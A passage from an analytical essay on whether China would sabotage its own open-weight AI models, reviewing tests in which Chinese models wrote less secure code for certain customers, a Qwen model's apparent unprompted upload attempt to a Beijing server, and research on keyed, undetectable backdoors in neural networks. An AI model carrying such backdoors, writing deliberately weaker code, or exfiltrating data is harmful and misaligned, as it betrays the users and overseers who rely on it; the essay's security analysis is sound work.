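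The state also needs to know more in advance to use a narrow trigger. It can use English as a trigger without knowing anything about its victims, but to use a contractor's project name, an official's voice or a hidden phrase, it has to choose the target before it trains the model. A hidden phrase also requires an insider. The developer can't add a target to weights that people have already downloaded. It could put new triggers into each new release, but the targets would have to install that release, and the developer would have to test every new backdoor for misfires.

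Domestic use therefore gives the state a strong reason not to sabotage all American software and only a weak one not to sabotage a single American contractor. A precise trigger for that contractor would put few Chinese users at risk of a misfire, but the state would need to know a lot about the contractor beforehand and would gain access to only one target.

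## Tests of whether Chinese models write worse code for foreign users

Three companies have tested whether Chinese models, as released, write less secure code for some customers than for others. The security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. In 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models, and Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. These tests differ from the experiments on selective triggers, in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

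All three tests reported that at least one Chinese model wrote worse code for customers Beijing might regard as opponents. If they are right, the same weights can treat users differently, and Chinese users who share a model with foreigners face less risk from sabotage than the argument from domestic use assumes. But most of the gaps are modest, and nobody has published the most relevant comparison, between code written for a Chinese government office and code written for a foreign one.

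### One task, many customers

In all three studies, researchers give a model the same programming task many times, change only the description of the customer, and count the security flaws in the code. The customer has no bearing on the task, so the description should not affect the number of flaws.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) combined 50 coding tasks with 121 customer descriptions and tested each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Many descriptions paired a type of organisation, such as a financial institution, with a place or group, such as Taiwan or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. Another language model rated the security of each answer. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it identified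 vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) covers more models with fewer tasks. In May 2026 the firm tested Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It used eight tasks, 27 customer descriptions and prompts in English and Chinese. The firm gives the number of trials as more than 2,800 in the main report but lists 3,389 runs in its technical appendix. It scored only 1,016 of those 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, and in the appendix it attributes the shortfall to refusals.

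Hirundo tested one model on one task but measured the result better. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that the company asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build a web service where people sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked, so the result did not depend on a language model's rating of the code. The model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 from neutral prompts, which either named no customer or mentioned a local football fan club's website.

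The table gives the main results. Hirundo's headline figures are relative increases, so the absolute rates come from a report by the Russian news site SecurityLab.

| Study | Model | Change of customer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | None named → industrial control system in Tibet | Vulnerable answers: 19% → 27.2% |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | None named → US federal agency | Vulnerability score: +130% |
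| Booz Allen | MiniMax M2.5 | Same | +20% |
| Booz Allen | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Same | +5% |
| Booz Allen | Kimi K2.5 | Same | No change |
| Booz Allen | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | −18% |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | Chinese → US defence contractor | Hackable apps: 59% → 70% |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | Neutral → Hong Kong democracy group | Apps that leak users' secrets: 37% → 47% |
| Luria | Qwen3-Coder | Neutral → US defence contractor, both with an instruction to write secure code | Hackable apps: 59% → 74% |

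The absolute rates make Hirundo's finding less dramatic. Luria writes that the American contractor's app was 19% more likely to be hackable, but even the Chinese defence contractor's app was hackable 59% of the time. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that anyone using this code would need other safeguards, whoever the customer was.

CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The app hashed passwords properly but had no working login, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

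### How much could be chance

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each customer description. For the Tibetan control system, 68 were vulnerable, compared with the 47 or 48 that the baseline rate would predict. If this had been the only comparison, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, and the Tibetan example is one of the largest increases. If none of the descriptions had any effect, the highest of the 120 measured rates would still be roughly 6 points above the true rate, compared with the 8-point gap observed for the Tibetan system.

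CrowdStrike's broader finding, that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, is probably more reliable. Its list of descriptions implies that each place or group appeared in 12 of them. That would give about 3,000 answers for each, enough to detect a gap of about three points, but CrowdStrike did not publish the averages for each place or group. Lawfare complained that it also left out how the Western models did when asked to write code for a control system in Tibet. If their code had also become worse, the cause might have nothing to do with China.

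Booz Allen's numbers are harder to judge because the firm gives neither the number of answers behind each percentage nor a margin of error. It says it repeated key tests up to 15 times. If the 1,016 scored answers were spread evenly, each model would have seven or eight for each customer description. MiniMax's 20% rise is about as large as Claude's 18% fall, and either could be due to chance. Qwen3-Coder's 130% rise is harder to attribute to chance, but it is a relative change in a composite score, not a change in the share of hackable programs.

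An error in the appendix is another reason for caution. The appendix says that every Chinese model refused "in all cases" to help American agencies with tasks aimed at China and complied with the same tasks aimed at Russia, but the highest refusal rate in its chart of China-related tasks is 80%.

Hirundo reports that all three of its gaps pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, but they pass it narrowly. Based on the published rates and numbers of apps, the 95% ranges are roughly:

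- 1 to 21 points for the American contractor compared with the Chinese one;
- 1 to 19 points for the Hong Kong group compared with neutral customers;
- 2 to 28 points for the American contractor when the prompt asked for secure code.

Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11, as anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports from the study's appendix. So the average gap across all programming tasks is probably smaller.

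SecurityLab reported on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no third-party replication and no response from the Qwen team. The three studies partly support each other, because they found gaps in a similar direction using different scoring methods. But Hirundo picked the model that had done worst in Booz Allen's test. All three companies could also benefit from an alarming result: CrowdStrike sells security products, Booz Allen promotes its own testing platform and wants Washington to ban Chinese models from government work, and Hirundo offers the remedy.

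### The missing Chinese ministry

To test whether a Chinese model writes safer code for the Chinese state than for foreign users, a researcher would ask it to write the same program for a Chinese government agency and for an American one. Booz Allen seems to have done this. In one of its 27 prompts, it requested code "for a People's Republic of China central government agency", and in three others it named engineers at Chinese companies. Neither the report nor the appendix gives a vulnerability result for any of these four prompts.

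Booz Allen also wrote a longer backstory about an engineer at a Chinese state-owned telecoms company and paired it with one about an American telecoms company. The two describe similar work under each country's own security standards, so they would make a fair comparison, but Booz Allen published no vulnerability scores for them either.

Without these results, Qwen3-Coder's 130% rise could mean that the model writes worse code for Americans or that it writes worse code for any government agency. If the Chinese agency's score had also risen by 130%, the finding would have no bearing on sabotage of foreigners.

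CrowdStrike's list includes Tibet and Hong Kong but no ordinary mainland customer, such as a bank in Shanghai, so it can't show whether such customers get safer code than foreign ones. The nearest available substitute for a Chinese state user is the Chinese defence contractor in Hirundo's test. It got safer code than its American counterpart, but the true difference could be as small as one point, and the result may not apply to a ministry.

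Another limitation is that Booz Allen published results only from its English prompts, and CrowdStrike's prompts were also in English. A Chinese ministry would write in Chinese, and behaviour tied to an English phrase does not always carry over to another language.

A better test would not be difficult, since the weights are public. Researchers could ask for the same programs for Chinese, American and Brazilian ministries, in Chinese and English, and attack the results as Hirundo did. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap, they would need about 1,500 apps for each customer, eight times as many as Hirundo built. They should also choose the tasks before seeing any results.

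### Political training as a cause

CrowdStrike suggests that the flaws are a side effect of political training, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a developer that trains a model to comply may unintentionally teach it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad. Such a word in a prompt could then make the model behave badly in general, including by writing worse code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this kind of effect, in which training a model on something narrow changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

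Political training affects the released weights. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. Sometimes the model planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the weights. In a test described by anoni.net, Qwen3.8-27B gave censored answers to 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese.

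The bias can also pass from one model to another. CrowdStrike tested the smaller version of R1 built on Meta's Llama, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's. Llama could have picked up the pattern when it was trained to imitate R1, so nobody would have had to target Tibetans or Uyghurs a second time.

Hirundo's attempt at a repair gives more evidence about the cause. The company retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its political alignment, and according to SecurityLab it used neither programming tasks nor the customer descriptions from the experiment. On Hirundo's own set of 500 sensitive questions, the share of censored or biased answers fell from 46.6% to 4%. The code gaps shrank as well:

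| Comparison | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors, hackable apps | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Hong Kong group and neutral customers, leaking apps | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| US contractor and neutral customers, hackable apps, with security instruction | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

Luria calls CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's findings "early evidence of backdoors", but Hirundo's own result suggests otherwise. Retraining a model on political questions should remove flaws that were a side effect of its political training, but there is no obvious reason why it would remove a backdoor that somebody had separately planted against American contractors.

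The repair is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. The gap between the two contractors narrowed by 10 points, but with so few apps, the margin of error on that change is about 14 points. The change in the third row is equally uncertain. Only the change for the Hong Kong group is clearly larger than chance would explain. In another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly worse code for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo takes this to mean that the effect had come to depend on the customer's type of organisation instead of its country.

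Kimi K2.5 complicates the political explanation. Booz Allen's appendix reports that Kimi refused sensitive requests, as other Chinese models did, and cited Chinese law when refusing. Yet its code was no worse for an American agency. Whether political training worsens a model's code may therefore depend on how the developer does it.

Ordinary safety rules could have a similar effect. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software, the model's reasoning cited a rule against helping with military systems. The model still wrote the program, but with more errors than usual, including six references to software libraries that don't exist. The quoted rule concerns weapons in general and doesn't mention China. An American model with a similar conflict between refusing and helping might also write poor code for a defence contractor.

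Context can affect the security of a model's code even when it has nothing to do with politics. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested agents on projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. The average gap between secure and insecure surroundings reached 35.4% on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, but was only 3.4% on 96 tasks that involved building web back ends. The agents recognised the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases when asked to explain themselves. So a model may have copied a security flaw from nearby code even if it can identify that flaw.

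### Inferring intent

Suppose the gaps are real. An analyst who wants to know whether somebody intended them has to compare how likely the same result would be with and without sabotage. In terms of odds,

odds of sabotage after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if there was sabotage ÷ chance of the result if there was none).

An analyst might initially put the chance that a developer sabotaged its model at 5%. If sabotage is twice as likely as political training to produce a gap like Hirundo's, finding such a gap raises that estimate to just under 10%. If both are equally likely to produce one, the estimate stays at 5%.

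Several features of the results fit sabotage poorly. A state trying to weaken American contractors' software would presumably want more than 11 extra hackable apps in every hundred. The main flaw in Hirundo's apps was that they didn't check whether data belonged to the person asking for it. Any logged-in user could exploit that, including a Russian spy or an ordinary criminal, so the flaw would give Beijing no special access. A saboteur also wouldn't want the model to refuse openly, because refusals attract the kind of testing that CrowdStrike did.

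On the other hand, an intelligence service might want a gap of only a few points because it would look like an accident, as in the scenario in *AI Integrity*. Beijing could then wait for one of the targets to install a flawed program. The tests can't exclude this, but they give no particular reason to believe it.

Some findings would be much stronger evidence of deliberate sabotage. Political training would be unlikely to produce a trigger that was an arbitrary string of characters, a model that went from almost never writing vulnerable code to almost always writing it when one word changed, or a recurring, unusual flaw that only the model's maker could exploit. Training records that contained deliberately weakened code for certain customers would prove it. None of the three companies reports any of these findings.

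Booz Allen's appendix says that the models "did not generate backdoors". This refers to the code they wrote, which contained exploitable mistakes but no hidden means of access. It doesn't establish that the models' weights are free of backdoors, and Booz Allen says only that it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. All three tests used broad categories of customer, so their prompts would not have triggered a backdoor tied to, for example, the internal name of one American weapons project.

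### The upload to Beijing

An incident in October 2026 raised the question of intent more directly. In *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that it had caught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next trying to upload a file. The model had been downloaded more than three million times from Hugging Face since August (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

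Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings, and tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's test environment had no outside connection and blocked the request. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal rule.

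Cohere, which sells models that compete with Qwen, said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Its co-founder Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought the behaviour was more likely left over from training.

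The security firm Check Point then recreated the moment before the upload and let the model continue from there 64 times, as it describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the destinations varied. A spy would need the model to send stolen files to a server the spy controlled, so varying addresses suggest that the model was making up plausible ones. A Chinese developer's training data could easily contain many Alibaba Cloud addresses. Antipov (2026) adds in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин* that the model had invented a conversation, which also looks more like confusion than theft.

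The content of the upload also fits this explanation, because a placeholder string is worthless to a spy. Someone could still argue that the model was testing the connection before sending real data. Replaying one moment 64 times can't show how the model would behave elsewhere, such as on a computer with valuable files. But the replays were a much better test than a single upload, and they weakened the case for a backdoor.

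If the Chinese state planted a backdoor that sent data to Beijing, it might not need a trigger that fired only for foreign users. In a Chinese ministry, the same backdoor would send files to a server inside China, perhaps one run by the state's own intelligence service. That would break the ministry's secrecy rules but do far less harm than giving the files to a foreign power. The state could therefore limit the harm to its own users through its choice of payload as well as trigger. However, network monitors can see uploads, and uploads from within China would give Chinese engineers a chance to discover the backdoor.

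### Unequal treatment from the same weights

For the argument from domestic use, the possibility of unequal treatment matters more than who intended it. Hirundo's American and Chinese contractors got their code from the same model file. If the gap between them is real, two users with identical copies of a model can face different risks. That would weaken the third premise, that sabotage in shared weights would endanger the state's own users. Those users would still face some danger, but perhaps less than foreigners.

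Such a gap can also go unnoticed for a long time. CrowdStrike published its findings ten months after R1's release, when many Chinese offices had already installed the model. Standard tools may not help much. SecurityLab reports that Hirundo scanned 1,840 apps with Semgrep, a program that looks for flaws in source code, using rules from Meta. The scanner flagged two apps, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144. Other rules might have caught more, but a developer that deliberately planted a modest gap could reasonably expect routine checks to miss it for months.

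The effect that CrowdStrike found would be a poor way to sabotage foreigners, though, because it could harm infrastructure inside China with no benefit to Beijing. The Chinese state wants Tibet's power stations and banks to work. But a state power company that told DeepSeek-R1, at least in English, that it was writing control software for Tibet might get worse code than a foreign company that said nothing about itself.

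The results for political groups are less clear. Beijing might be pleased if a Hong Kong democracy group's app leaked its members' secrets, even though the group is on Chinese territory. The same is true of Falun Gong and some Uyghur organisations. If the models wrote worse code specifically for the Communist Party's opponents, wherever they live, that would fit these results fairly well. It would not fit the result for the Tibetan control system, and a Uyghur restaurant owner in Urumqi who wants a booking website is not an opponent of the Party either.

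The pattern follows political sensitivity more closely than nationality, as one would expect if political training caused it. That training may even affect Chinese users more than foreigners. A study in *PNAS Nexus*, as summarised by anoni.net, found that every model tested, Chinese or not, refused political questions more often in Chinese than in English. Nobody has published a test of whether the security flaws are also more common in Chinese. If they are, a local official in Lhasa who mentions Tibet when requesting software in Chinese could get worse code than an exile group requesting the same program in English.

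## Backdoors that only their maker can activate

An ordinary trigger can misfire on Chinese users, and an adversary who discovers it can use it against them. A keyed backdoor would avoid both problems because it responds only to input prepared with a secret key.

NSA officials call a weakness that only they can exploit "nobody but us", or NOBUS. *Nobody But Us* (Buchanan, 2017) explains why the idea became attractive. In the Second World War, Germany used the Enigma cipher machine and American forces used one called SIGABA, so the Allies could attack Enigma without endangering their own messages. Today governments, companies and terrorists use the same operating systems and encryption methods. The NSA has to break foreign codes and protect American ones, and a weakness that only it could exploit would let it do both.

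According to Buchanan, a country like North Korea, which depends little on computers, faces no such tension. A state's reliance on its own models may therefore lead it to sabotage them more carefully rather than give up sabotage.

A weakness can be exclusive because rivals lack the means to exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a flaw that takes "four acres" of supercomputers to use. That advantage shrinks as computers improve. A weakness can also be exclusive because exploiting it requires a secret key, and it stays exclusive until somebody steals the key or breaks the underlying mathematics.

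A key makes accidental activation practically impossible. If passing the check by chance is as hard as guessing a 128-bit number, then at the billion domestic requests a day assumed earlier, China would expect one misfire about every 10²⁷ years. The key also prevents capture, because an adversary who finds the backdoor can't activate it without the key. But a key doesn't protect China from flawed products that return to it, or from the cost of cleaning up after an exposure.

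### DES

In the 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards wanted a single cipher for all of the government's unclassified data. It chose an IBM design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and asked the NSA to help evaluate it. Critics alleged that the NSA had put a "trapdoor" in the cipher for its own use and had forced IBM to shorten the key.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) rejects the first allegation and partly supports the second. The committee found that the NSA "did not tamper with the design" but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. It also found that the NSA had indirectly helped develop the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. The evidence was classified, so outsiders could not check these findings.

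IBM had added to the suspicion by refusing to disclose all its design criteria, saying the NSA had asked it to keep them secret. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had used the secret criteria to make the S-boxes resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that academics did not publish until around 1990.

The short key was a real weakness, though. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values, and an attacker with enough computing power can try them all. Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought a machine costing $10–12 million could do this in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Few organisations other than a major intelligence agency could have justified buying such a machine, so the short key may have worked much like a NOBUS weakness for some years. By 1998 the Electronic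 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could build a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

The claim that the NSA wanted a short key so that it could read other people's messages is still unproven. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes an NSA evaluator named George, who said the agency had tried to make DES as strong as possible because the American government and banks would use it: "It had to be as good as advertised." George had an interest in defending the agency, but the NSA also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the cipher was easy to break.

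DES is therefore some of the best historical evidence that domestic use restrains a state. The NSA knew that Americans would depend on the cipher, and it helped to remove a subtle flaw that it might have kept for itself. But DES protected only unclassified data, so the secrets the NSA cared about most did not depend on it. According to Route Fifty, none of the teams that evaluated DES expected it to last nearly as long as it did, and nobody had provided for a longer key. A planner who expected Chinese offices to stop using a sabotaged model within a few years could make the same mistake.

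### Dual_EC

Dual_EC is a random number generator that NIST, the American standards agency, published as a standard in 2006. Encryption software uses such generators to create keys, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can often read the encrypted messages.

Checkoway and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain how a secret key can make this possible. The standard contains two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. The generator also has a secret internal number, s. Its visible output comes from the point sQ, and its next internal number comes from sP. If somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ, then

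d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

That person can calculate the next internal number from the output and predict everything that follows. In the case Checkoway and colleagues studied, the output revealed 30 of the 32 bytes needed, so an eavesdropper had to try only 65,536 possibilities for the rest. As far as anyone publicly knows, the generator is secure against people who don't know d. Finding d from P and Q would require breaking elliptic curve cryptography in general, but whoever chose P and Q could have known d from the start.

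Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed in 2007 that such a key could exist. The claim that the NSA planted it comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported by the New York Times in 2013. Checkoway and colleagues write that the reporting "strongly" implied this, while Buchanan treats it as fact and adds that the NSA became the "sole editor" of the specification. Reuters reported that the NSA had also secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the generator in some of its products. There is no public proof that the NSA held d for the standard's constants, but the evidence that it designed the weakness is strong.

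The generator was an American standard, and American agencies and companies used products that contained it. If the NSA planted the weakness, this domestic use didn't restrain it, presumably because it trusted that nobody else could exploit the weakness without the key. In *The Mole in the Model* (2026), the security researcher David Kaplan compares the constants to model weights because users accept both on trust and can't recognise a harmful one by looking at it.

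### The changed lock in Juniper's firewalls

The American company Juniper Networks added Dual_EC to the software of its NetScreen firewalls in October 2008, using its own value of Q instead of the standard one. Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed what happened next by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the software.

The 2008 version also contained other changes that made an attack practical. Juniper had meant to pass Dual_EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden it, but a programming error kept the second generator from running in the default configuration. The software also began sending 32 random bytes instead of 20 at the start of each encrypted connection, which gave an eavesdropper enough output for the attack. Juniper's own engineers apparently made these changes. Nobody has publicly established whether the changes were honest mistakes, how Juniper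 chose its Q, or whether anyone knew the matching d.

In 2012, intruders who had gained access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with their own value and changed little else except the expected answer to a self-test. Juniper shipped the altered software in official updates until December 2015 to customers that included the federal government. Anyone who held the intruders' key could decrypt customers' connections, and no test of the output could reveal the change, because the numbers still looked random. To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q and decrypted the device's connections.

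The intruders changed the lock, so they could use the existing mechanism without stealing or calculating the original key. Building such a mechanism from scratch would have required much larger changes to the software, which Juniper's engineers might have noticed.

Juniper, an American company, sold a product containing a mechanism with room for a secret key, and outsiders took over that mechanism for about three years. Buchanan says the commonly assumed story is that an NSA backdoor was turned against Americans, but the NSA's part is unproven because Juniper used its own constant.

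### Keyed backdoors in models

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that machine-learning models can contain keyed backdoors too. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could secretly sell the bank's customers a tiny change to their applications, such as to a few digits of the amount requested, that would guarantee approval.

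Their proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and do not write text. One construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid signature. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If so, someone without the key can't efficiently find even one input on which the sabotaged model behaves differently from the original. Seeing inputs that activate the backdoor doesn't help them make new ones. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from people who examine the weights.

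Their other approach hides the backdoor much better, but the trigger is the same small change every time, so anyone who sees a single triggered input can activate the backdoor at will. A dishonest developer tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the model. Under accepted assumptions about certain hard mathematical problems, no efficient method can then tell the sabotaged model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer.

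A state that feared blowback would want both guarantees. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that they are possible together in networks whose developer has scrambled them with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this technique is still impractical. A scrambled release would also attract attention, because Qwen and DeepSeek are not published in that form.

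The result closest to Qwen and DeepSeek is by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. According to Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, nobody with realistic computing power can activate these backdoors without the key, even with full access to the weights. Safety testers could run prompts for years without seeing the harmful behaviour. But the design does not guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who examines the weights, so a foreign laboratory might find a suspicious structure without learning what it does.

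### Why poisoned examples are not enough

Most of the backdoors in the experiments described earlier came from training a model on poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method can't produce a backdoor with the protection of a cryptographic key if the secret rule for triggering it affects the training only through the labels, which mark each example as triggered or normal. The model can't learn a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, and if it can learn the rule, an investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too by running the same training.

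Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the sabotaged models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and investigators reconstructed the rule with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the models nor the investigators did better than chance. The models had memorised many of their training examples but could not distinguish new triggers from other inputs.

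An investigator still needs examples of the trigger, which can be hard to get. In another test, the backdoor activated only when several phrases appeared together, and Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the sabotaged model itself. This worked well for one or two phrases and took more examples for three to eight. With ten phrases, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. A complicated trigger can therefore increase the number of examples needed to capture the backdoor, but it doesn't guarantee that capture will fail.

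According to these findings, such backdoors are harder for outsiders to plant than for developers. A spy who slips poisoned documents into a company's training data can't use the documents' labels to install a cryptographic lock. A Chinese developer acting under state orders could write one into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did. But the developer would need cryptographers as well as people who know how to train models, so more people would know about the sabotage.

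### Further training, compression and noise

A keyed backdoor is useful only if it survives what users do to a downloaded model, such as training it on their own data or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can make a signature-based backdoor survive ordinary further training by building the network so that training leaves its weights unchanged. But users would become suspicious if they found that the model couldn't learn anything new. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a working version for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They put the signature check in a separate component beside the network, which further training doesn't change. But that component would be conspicuous in an open-weight release, because users normally load the weights into standard software that has no place for it. The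 check is also lost if someone trains a new model on the original model's answers.

Backdoors hidden inside the network have survived some attempts to disable them. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two types of modern image classifier, and these initially worked 85–100% of the time. The researchers then removed some weights, limited the size of others or added random noise, stopping when normal accuracy had fallen by 5%. The lowest success rates were 44% after removing weights, 35% after limiting their size and 55% after adding noise, but most were much higher. In one model they tested, the backdoor also remained effective through five rounds of further training. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their own backdoor in some image classifiers more than in others.

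Neither of these designs would protect a state from capture as well as a signature does. Choudhary and colleagues add the same pattern to every image, so one intercepted example could reveal it. Eggen and colleagues assume that a strong investigator could estimate their secret direction, and they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues offer a proof of undetectability, but Eggen and colleagues object that it compares the sabotaged model with a copy of the original to which the attackers have added noise, rather than with the original.

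Most evidence on language models comes from ordinary backdoors without a key. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one triggered by input length, whose success rate fell to about 40% after training on an unrelated task. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), standard backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of training, although one designed to persist did better. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) examines backdoors that compression activates. In small language models, they almost completely failed to carry over to two common methods of compressing weights to four bits.

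A cryptographic check might be more fragile than these backdoors, because a small error anywhere in the calculation can change the answer. A developer could add redundancy to correct such errors, but it could not test every way users might later alter the model. If the check in a copy abroad rejected a valid key, the state would lose a target, but nobody at home would be harmed. It would be worse for the state if damage made the check accept input without a valid key.

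Users may also be able to disable a backdoor that they can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues show that running a classifier on several slightly altered copies of an input can cancel a small trigger, provided the user knows roughly how large the trigger is. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser 2024) describes ways to remove undetectable backdoors altogether, though only for certain kinds of task. Users of a language model might do something similar by having another program reword every prompt, since changing one character can invalidate a signature, but this would not suit a programmer whose code has to stay exactly as it is.

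### What the key leaves exposed

The key can be stolen. The NSA reportedly kept a Windows exploit called EternalBlue secret for five years, though one employee said the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable if it got out. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in 2017. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but hackers still infected hundreds of thousands of computers and forced parts of Britain's National Health Service to shut down. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows, not a planted backdoor, but a stolen key to Qwen would create a similar danger. It might be worse, because Alibaba can't send a patch to every office that has downloaded the weights.

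An adversary could also take over the existing backdoor, as the intruders did at Juniper. It would have to find the check in the weights, substitute its own public key and get the altered file onto Chinese servers. Comparing checksums would reveal the switch if an office used the original file, but many offices use converted or retrained copies. However, an adversary that could replace a ministry's model could plant a new backdoor instead. That is much easier in a language model than in Juniper's software, so the existing backdoor would save the adversary less work than it saved the intruders at Juniper.

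A signature stops other people from making new triggers but not from reusing old ones. A signed comment hidden in published code could therefore reach Chinese programmers just as an ordinary secret phrase could, and an adversary who found it could send it to Chinese offices on purpose. The state could limit the damage by making each signature valid only alongside details specific to the target, such as the name of an internal project, but it would then again need to know a lot about the target in advance.

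As with an ordinary secret phrase, the state also has to get the signed text to the target. It could use an insider, send an email that an AI assistant will read, or post the text on a website that agents visit. Reaching one contractor this way is plausible, but reaching thousands of companies at once would mean putting the text in widely used code or on popular websites, where it would also activate the backdoor in models run by Chinese users.

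A keyed backdoor therefore suits a few valuable operations better than the mass sabotage of foreign software. Ordinary tests would not activate it, so a key could lower the chance of discovery before first use to below about 28%, the point at which sabotage becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. But the first operation would leave the signed text in the victim's records, perhaps alongside the damage it caused. A state might so save the backdoor for a war, and until then, Chinese offices would face the risk of a stolen key.

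## Whether the agencies that decide would count the harm at home

The decision rules so far treat China as one careful planner who adds up every gain and loss. But a state consists of many agencies, and the one that ran a sabotage operation would seldom be the one that suffered from it. An intelligence service could win praise and a bigger budget for breaking into an American defence contractor. If the backdoor misfired, it would harm a hospital in Chengdu or a power company in Guizhou, and another ministry would have to deal with the damage.

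Those who would lose from a policy usually get a chance to object. When PLA officers wanted China to sell dollars to punish the United States, the central bank knew about the proposal and talked the government out of it. A hospital using a backdoored model could not object, because the operation would depend on its not knowing about the backdoor. Nor would it know to choose another model or check generated code more carefully. The officers who wanted the operation would probably also supply the estimate of how likely it was to go wrong.

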